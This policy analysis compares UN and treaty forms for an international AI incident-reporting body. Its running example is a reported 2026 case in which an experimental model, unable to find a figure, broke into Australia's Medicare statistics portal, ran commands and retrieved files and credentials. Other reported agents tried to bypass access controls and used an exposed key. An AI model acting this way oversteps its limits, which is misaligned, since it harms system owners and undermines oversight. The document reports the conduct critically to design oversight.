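Australia is designing its own rules. In September 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published *Terms of Reference* for a review, asking it to consider reporting thresholds, AI companies' notification duties, and Australia's part in common global standards. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information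 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a planned regulator could penalize companies that do not notify the government "rapidly", and that legislation should follow in 2027.

### The Medicare breach under each legal form

These plans are a response to the incident used as the running example. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model could not find the figure, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands and retrieved internal files, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical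 records.

The dates come from emails and messages that the government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
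| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)), and OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). But the Australian government also took nine days to pass the news from one of its own inboxes to the prime minister's office.

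Suppose an AI body had existed in June and its treaty, if it had one, required a developer to tell its own government about an incident within 72 hours of identifying it. The government would then have had another 24 hours to tell the body.

| Legal form | Who has to report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | Nobody | – | – |
| Specialized agency, with the United States and Australia as members | OpenAI, then the United States | The US government, then the agency | 15 August, then 16 August |
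| Related organization with the same members and treaty terms | OpenAI, then the United States | The US government, then the organization | 15 August, then 16 August |
| Either treaty organization, with Australia but not the United States | Australia | The organization | 16 September, a day after it confirmed the weakness |

OpenAI, the United States and Australia could all have reported the breach voluntarily to a Secretariat office. OpenAI might have preferred an office staffed around the clock to a public inbox, but nothing would have required it to report any sooner.

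The specialized agency and the related organization produce the same results because their treaty terms are identical. If both countries had joined, either organization could have warned Australia on 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email. If only Australia had joined, it would have received no earlier warning, but its report could have reached other governments with similar portals a week before the public announcement.

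Australia's planned law might achieve nearly as much for Australia as a treaty would. If it required companies selling AI services in the country to notify the government within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to do so by 15 August. If a small country passed such a law, a developer might stop selling there rather than comply, so a small country would gain much more from a treaty.

OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, almost two-thirds of the time before its email, so a reporting deadline would not have helped during that period. It found the breach only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack in July. A treaty that required only reporting would give companies a reason not to look for breaches, so it also needs to require them to check what agents have done.

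### Clauses for a duty to report AI incidents

The terms below combine the parts of existing agreements that have worked best. They would fit either kind of treaty organization, and a Security Council resolution could impose most of them.

| Clause | Proposed rule | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A short list of events that states must always report, and a four-question test for the rest | Health regulations |
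| Deadline | 72 hours for the developer, then 24 hours for its government | Health regulations |
| Content | What happened, which systems and countries it affected, whether the danger continues, and whom to call | 1986 convention |
| Confidentiality | Limits on who sees technical details and on the use of reports in court | Australian rules on cyber incidents |
| Verification | A duty to answer questions within 24 hours and to obtain the developer's logs | Health regulations and Chemical Weapons Convention |
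| Consequence | Penalties for companies that hide incidents, and a public list of states that do not answer | Australia's planned law |

The duty to report must depend on more than the harm an incident causes. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a rule like California's would not have covered it. States should always have to report when an AI agent breaks into another organization's system or escapes from a test environment, or when someone steals an advanced model. For any other incident, they could ask four questions. Did the system do something its developer had not authorized? Could the same thing happen in other countries? Did it cause serious harm, or nearly do so? Is the weakness still unfixed? States would have to report the incident if the answer to at least two of these was yes.

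The other Australian incidents in Gibson's account are harder to classify. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get around access controls at a health research institute. They also used an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency, and it is unclear whether the agency's policies allowed this. Developers could list failed attempts in a monthly summary, which would keep a small duty desk from receiving too many alerts to handle. In doubtful cases, developers should report promptly and let the system's owner decide whether the access was permitted.

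The deadline should start when the developer has good reason to think an incident has occurred, rather than when it finishes its investigation. OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after making its internal record. Developers should also have to keep their agents' logs for at least a year and check them within, say, two weeks of a test, to catch incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the checking would have to be largely automatic. Each government should name a contact point that is staffed day and night, as the 1986 convention provides.

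First reports will often be wrong, and the treaty should treat corrections as normal. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a later statement, it said the model had retrieved credentials. The people securing a system need this information to decide whether to change the keys. A short notice on the third day and a fuller one after two weeks would be more useful than a polished account a month later. The full trace of what the agent did, which Clément Delangue wants companies to share, could accompany the second notice.

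Confidentiality has to protect both governments and companies. Governments with the same weakness need the technical details quickly, but everyone else should wait until the owner has fixed it. Companies will write less if prosecutors can use every sentence against them. Australia already restricts how agencies may use what companies voluntarily tell them about cyber incidents, and its review suggested similar protection for AI reports. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, which could discourage companies from reporting. One way to reconcile the two proposals is to bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them gather other evidence, and to withdraw the protection from any company that reports late or lies.

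Verification should begin with questions, which take little effort. The body could ask a state about a news story or a researcher's tip, and the state would have to reply within a day and obtain the logs if asked. If it refused, the body could tell other governments what it knew. Visits to a developer's offices or data centres belong in an optional protocol, because North Korea and Iran show that a right of access achieves little against a state willing to violate it.

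The company should be the first to face consequences for a missed report. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can deter firms as rich as the leading developers and wants their leaders to face criminal liability. Criminal penalties make most sense for deliberate concealment. If executives could go to prison merely because an incident occurred, they would have a strong reason to hide it.

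States are harder to punish, but the body could publish the questions each state had failed to answer, and its governing body could suspend the voting rights of repeat offenders. The body should still send these states warnings, because the warnings protect hospitals and power grids, and the people who depend on those services did not decide to withhold information.

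## Combining the forms and choosing an order

A duty to report AI incidents needs a treaty or a Chapter VII decision, and either could take years. Governments can do useful work in the meantime, because they can combine the three legal forms or change from one to another. The UN has turned one of its bodies into a specialized agency, and it staffs a board that enforces a drugs treaty. Members of existing agencies have also added new duties to treaties already in force.

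### Starting as a UN body and converting later

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps developing countries build up industry, began as a subsidiary organ that the General Assembly created in November 1966. The Secretary-General appointed its head with the Assembly's approval, and the UN's regular budget paid its administrative costs. No government had to ratify anything, so UNIDO could open in January 1967.

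Developing countries wanted UNIDO to have its own budget and governing bodies. At a conference in Lima in 1975 they won support for converting it into a specialized agency, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea that September. Another conference adopted a constitution in April 1979, but it took effect only in June 1985. The Assembly approved the relationship agreement that December, nineteen years after it had created UNIDO.

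An unusual entry-into-force clause caused much of the delay. At least 80 states had to ratify the constitution, and then at least 80 of them had to consult one another and notify the UN that they agreed to bring it into force. More than 80 had ratified by 1983, but the second step let them wait for the large contributors, and talks about budgets and senior posts dragged on. The United States ratified in 1983 and the Soviet Union in May 1985, a month before the constitution took effect.

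UNIDO's delay did less damage than the maritime organization's ten-year wait because the old UNIDO kept working throughout. An AI incident desk could also keep working while governments negotiated and ratified a treaty. The treaty should take effect automatically once enough states have ratified it, without UNIDO's second step.

UNIDO's supporters may have underestimated the financial risk of converting it into a specialized agency. Before 1985, every UN member owed a share of its administrative costs. After the conversion, only UNIDO's own members did, and they could leave. The United States left at the end of 1996, and Britain and France followed in the 2010s. An AI office that converted would run the same risk, so its supporters should first be fairly sure that the main contributors would join and stay.

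The desk would also have to transfer its files. A company that had described a security weakness to UN staff in confidence might object if the file passed to an organization with a different membership. The desk could avoid this dispute by telling companies from the start that a successor body might inherit their reports, and by letting them ask it to delete technical details that were no longer needed.

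### Treaty duties with UN staff

States can accept binding duties without founding a new agency. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, governments must send the International Narcotics Control Board yearly estimates of the morphine and other controlled drugs they need for medicine and science. They must also report how much they have produced, traded, used and seized. The convention took effect in December 1964, after 40 states had joined, and the Board began work in 1968. More than 180 states now belong to the convention.

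ECOSOC elects the Board's 13 members for five-year terms. Three come from candidates nominated by WHO and ten from candidates nominated by governments, and all serve as individuals. No country is guaranteed a seat, and the American member lost his in 2001. ECOSOC can dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions of the post, but only if nine Board members recommend it, a protection José Bustani did not have at the OPCW.

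The Secretary-General supplies the Board's staff and appoints its secretary after consulting the Board, and the UN budget pays for them. This saves the cost of a separate headquarters and payroll, though it exposes the Board to the UN's cash shortages and hiring freezes. The Secretary-General has less control over what the Board publishes, because the convention requires the publication of its reports. A Secretary-General has no right to delete a finding from them, as Ban Ki-moon could when he took the Saudi-led coalition off a list in his own report.

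If a government does not send its estimate on time, the Board makes one for it. Exporting countries are not supposed to ship more than the estimate allows, so a government that stays silent loses control of a figure that matters to its hospitals. When the Board suspects a serious breach, it can go further in stages:

1. It asks the government for an explanation.
2. It calls on the government to correct the problem.
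3. It alerts the other parties and ECOSOC.
4. It recommends that the other parties stop trading controlled drugs with the country.

These decisions need two-thirds of the whole Board, or nine votes. The Board has seldom gone beyond private contacts and public criticism, and a determined government can ignore both. Canada legalized recreational cannabis in 2018 although the Board considered this a breach of the convention, and the law stayed in force.

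An AI treaty could set up a similar board of independent experts, require governments to report incidents to it, and have Secretariat staff run the duty desk. If a government did not report an incident that had become public, the board could publish its own account based on the victim's logs, which would give the government a reason to supply a better one. The board could also recommend that members stop using a dangerous system until its developer had fixed it.

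The comparison fails on one point. Governments license the legal drug trade, so they already have the figures the Board wants, but most would need new laws to obtain an AI developer's logs.

### Adding duties to an existing treaty

The United States and China both belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and its members could add rules on AI incidents by revising its regulations at a conference. However, a proposal to regulate AI through ITU would revive much the same quarrel as the last attempt at a major revision, in Dubai in December 2012. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign the new text, 89 did so. The United States and 54 others did not, many because they feared that it would lead to government control of the internet. The older regulations still applied to the countries that stayed out, so the conference left the world with two sets of rules.

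Narrower additions are more likely to succeed. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that does not follow one must notify the organization of the difference. The Council could use this power to require reports on AI failures in aircraft or air traffic control, but it could not act against an AI agent that broke into a health statistics portal.

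The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is more relevant to the Medicare breach. It requires each party to name a contact point available day and night, and an AI protocol could use the same network. However, parties cannot consider a protocol until at least 60 states have joined the convention. A crime treaty is also an awkward fit for incidents that nobody intended. When OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal, Australia needed to know quickly, whether or not anyone had committed an offence.

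### Published proposals and the forms they imply

Some of the most recent proposals would start small. In *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a July 2026 opinion essay in PassBlue, the former UN official Gabriel Accascina argues that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. He wants to use assets the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, to form a small standing unit that evaluates advanced models. He sees no need for a new agency at the start. The leading laboratories already voluntarily let government institutes in Britain and the United States test their models, and Accascina would invite them to give the UN the same access.

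This is a proposal for a Secretariat office or a shared UN service, and it has the strengths and weaknesses of that form. The unit could open quickly, but a company could withdraw its model at any time. Accascina answers doubts about American and Chinese cooperation by noting that an agreement on nuclear safeguards also looked impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened. His comparison leaves out that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to open its weapons programme to inspectors in 1957. The history therefore supports a modest beginning better than it supports early access to the leading laboratories.

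Incident monitoring also appeals to people who want the UN to do less. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks governments should handle AI nationally where they can. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that detecting incidents and sharing information about them is one area where international action might be achievable. Her argument is compatible with any of the three forms.

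Dario Amodei described a sequence of steps to the Security Council in September. Countries would start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then create systems for checking one another's commitments, and then a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An incident body could reasonably reverse the last two steps, because governments can send alerts without inspecting anyone.

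The strictest recent plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extreme danger. The plan proposes that countries led by the United States and China ban the largest training runs and verify the ban by tracking AI chips. This would require a treaty organization with inspectors. If that organization also covered military AI, the IAEA's form would suit it better than a specialized agency's.

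Older academic designs are useful mainly for the mechanisms they suggest. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) proposed an international AI organization. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed one that would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether a country's AI rules met an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The import ban gives outsiders a reason to join, but few governments could sustain a ban on both American and Chinese AI.

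Cass-Beggs, Clare, Dimowo and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggested a treaty with general aims and procedures, to which governments could later add protocols with firmer duties. The best precedent is the pair of treaties protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained few firm obligations, but in September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The UN Environment Programme, a subsidiary organ of the Assembly, staffs both.

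| Proposal | Main task | Form it implies |
|---|---|---|
| PassBlue essay, 2026 | Testing advanced models by invitation | Secretariat office or shared UN service |
| Amodei's sequence, 2026 | Narrow bans, verification, then global alerts | Separate agreements, then probably a treaty organization |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | Banning the largest training runs | Treaty organization with inspectors |
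| UN system white paper, 2024 | Several tasks, with no single design for all of them | A combination, beginning with existing UN bodies |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | General aims first, firmer duties later | Framework treaty, possibly with UN staff |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certifying national rules | Specialized agency or related organization |

None of these designs settles whether the United States and China would join.

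### What governments said in 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. But the governments that raised it in 2026 want different things.

President Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift toward global governance. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". Yet that same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The administration apparently objects more to being bound by a universal body than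 to exchanging warnings with a rival.

American policy has also changed before. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, and China followed with its own. But Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that winning American support for a larger UN role would be "an extremely uphill task".

China has taken nearly the opposite public position. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for a widely agreed global framework soon. He also asked countries to improve their emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua. A month later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls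 for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

China supports a framework, but neither statement, as Xinhua reported it, offered to give other governments the records of Chinese developers. Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticized exclusive "small circles". He promoted WAICO, which has no clear power to make reporting compulsory. A short treaty on incident reports would show how much information China is willing to share.

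Many developing countries worry that safety rules will keep technology from them. Pakistan, a founding signatory of WAICO, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". An incident body could address this concern by giving every member the same warnings, and help in acting on them, without restricting what anyone may buy.

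### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States had discussed AI before the summit of September 2026. Their leaders met in San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to a dialogue, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In May 2026, the leaders again agreed to hold talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials then held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

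The leaders went further during Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces an "AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

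On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert. The article cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

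*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still thought such steps important. The channel could matter a great deal if an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company, but it would not help Australia, which is not part of it. In the Medicare case, the United States could have kept every promise in the September text without telling the Australian government anything.

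The channel could still become the first part of a wider system. If American and Chinese officials agree on a form for alerts and a list of incidents, other governments could adopt both. The two governments might also copy less sensitive alerts to a UN desk, after removing details that would help an attacker. They could start this by exchanging letters, and neither would have to accept inspections.

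### The Barbados summit

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and other organizations attended, according to Xinhua. António Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that would include common approaches to testing and support for countries that lack the means to test. He acknowledged that no single model would suit every country.

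It is not entirely clear what Guterres expects within a year. allAfrica quotes him asking member states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop the framework in that time. Governments took eleven months to agree on the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which imposes duties on states. They could perhaps agree on a political declaration by November 2027, but they are very unlikely to have a treaty in force by then. Guterres's successor will have to do most of the persuading.

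The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also asked for support for an international effort to keep advanced models under human control. Finland's government linked this to a call by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development* (2026). These requests do not oblige any state to report AI incidents to the UN.

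Two leaders suggested putting pressure on AI developers through conditions on sales or market access, which would not depend on American or Chinese consent. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a country's ability to cut off an AI system in an emergency should be "a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed that call. Barbados is too small to impose such terms alone, but developers would find it hard to ignore a group that included the European Union.

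### Choosing a form for the incident body

The best form for a body that receives incident reports and warns governments depends on which major AI powers will accept a duty to report. The table applies to a body that deals with civilian AI.

| Who accepts the duty | Form | First legal act | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Specialized agency with a short reporting treaty | General Assembly resolution that calls a treaty conference and opens an interim desk | Serious incidents at American or Chinese developers become public before the agency has a report |
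| One of them | Reporting treaty with an elected expert board and Secretariat staff | ECOSOC resolution that calls a treaty conference | The absent power leaves most of the board's questions unanswered for a year |
| Neither | Secretariat desk in ODET with voluntary reports | General Assembly resolution that sets the desk's tasks, hours and minimum staff | Most incidents that affect several countries reach the desk through the news |

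If both powers join, an agency would have the information and money it needs. Under the UN scale, they would together owe 42% of its assessed contributions, and its budget would be separate from that of the UN, which is in a cash crisis. If they also wanted to cover military AI, they could base a related organization on the same treaty instead.

The treaty could require both powers to ratify, because neither is likely to accept the duty unless the other does. A fallback clause would stop either from blocking the treaty indefinitely. For example, if the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could meet and decide to bring it into force without the missing power.

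The interim desk would work in the meantime, and the two powers could send it alerts from their own channel. Once the treaty applied, one late report might have an innocent explanation, such as a developer's slow review of old logs. Two or three late reports in a year would suggest that national reporting laws were weak or that a government was withholding information.

If only one power joins, the body's main problem will be to avoid appearing to serve that power. Judging by the statements of 2026, China is more likely to join. In a new agency without the United States, China would be the largest contributor, and the US government could dismiss any warning about an American company as Chinese pressure. Giving the task to WAICO would strengthen that impression.

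A board modelled on the narcotics board would reduce this problem. ECOSOC would elect the board's experts. Even if the United States stayed outside the treaty, it could nominate an expert and vote whenever it had a seat on ECOSOC. All UN members would owe a share of the staff costs. The United States would probably object to paying its share, and its arrears could harm the board. But the American government could start answering the board's questions at any time without the embarrassment of joining a Chinese-led organization.

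Article 62 of the Charter allows ECOSOC to call a treaty conference. The decision takes a simple majority of the members voting, and no state has a veto. The treaty should enter into force once any 20 or so states ratify it. If the absent power ignored the board's questions for a year, the board would know little about that country's developers beyond what their victims could find out. Its members should then focus on rules for companies that sell in their markets, since another request to the government would be unlikely to help.

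The same arrangement would also suit the less likely case that the United States joined and China did not. The board would see more of the evidence about the leading American developers, and China could cooperate later without having to accept an American-led body.

If neither the United States nor China joins, a treaty organization would take its members years to negotiate and give them little information about what happened inside the leading laboratories. A desk of six or more duty staff in ODET would be more worthwhile. It could take voluntary reports from governments, companies and researchers, and pass on warnings without naming a source that feared retaliation. Both countries could also use it when that suited them.

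The Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that opens in September 2027, would be a convenient time to adopt the founding resolution. Stokel-Walker reports that Oweke expects the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to be reviewed in 2027 or 2028. However, governments can table a resolution at any time.

National laws would have to require companies to report incidents, and governments could copy the reports to the desk. If many countries used the same form and deadline, companies would have less paperwork and governments would already have most of the text for a treaty. If the desk still learned of most incidents from the news after a year, it would need stronger reporting laws more than extra staff.

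In December 2026 neither power had accepted a duty to report to the UN, so the third row of the table describes the current situation. Even if that changed, the desk would be a sensible first step, because it could operate while states ratified either of the other two forms. Governments could open it in January 2028, negotiate the reporting treaty while it operates, and choose between a board and an agency once they knew who would join.

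### Would a weak first step reduce the pressure for a stronger one?

A small Secretariat office could give governments that oppose a treaty an excuse to delay one. After a serious AI incident, they could say that the UN already had a body for the purpose and that it only needed more time. Diplomats also have limited attention, and supporters might spend several years defending the office's six posts in the Fifth Committee instead of negotiating binding rules.

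The history of the UN Environment Programme partly supports this objection. The General Assembly created the programme in 1972 as a subsidiary organ, and it still is one. In 2007, 46 countries backed a French call to replace it with a stronger UN environment organization, but the 2012 Rio conference only enlarged its governing council to include all UN members. UNIDO did become a specialized agency, but that took nineteen years, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

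However, in two cases a weak text gave governments something to build on when the danger became obvious. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines helped negotiators finish the nuclear accident convention within five months of Chernobyl, and the ozone convention led to binding cuts in two and a half years. The environment programme's history also does not prove that the programme prevented a stronger body, since many governments would have opposed one anyway.

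Refusing the desk would leave other governments without warnings or a record of what they had missed, and it would not make the United States or China more willing to sign a treaty. A public count of late and missing reports would be one of the best arguments for a binding duty, because it would show ministers how often the voluntary system had failed.

The founding resolution can make complacency harder. The desk's mandate could expire after three years unless the Assembly renewed it, which would force a debate on whether voluntary reporting was enough. The resolution could also request that the Scientific Panel publish each year how many serious incidents the desk learned of late and how many it learned of from someone other than the responsible government. If the late cases exceeded an agreed share, the Assembly would have to vote on calling a treaty conference. A majority could still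 vote no, but each government would have to vote publicly after receiving the list of missed incidents.
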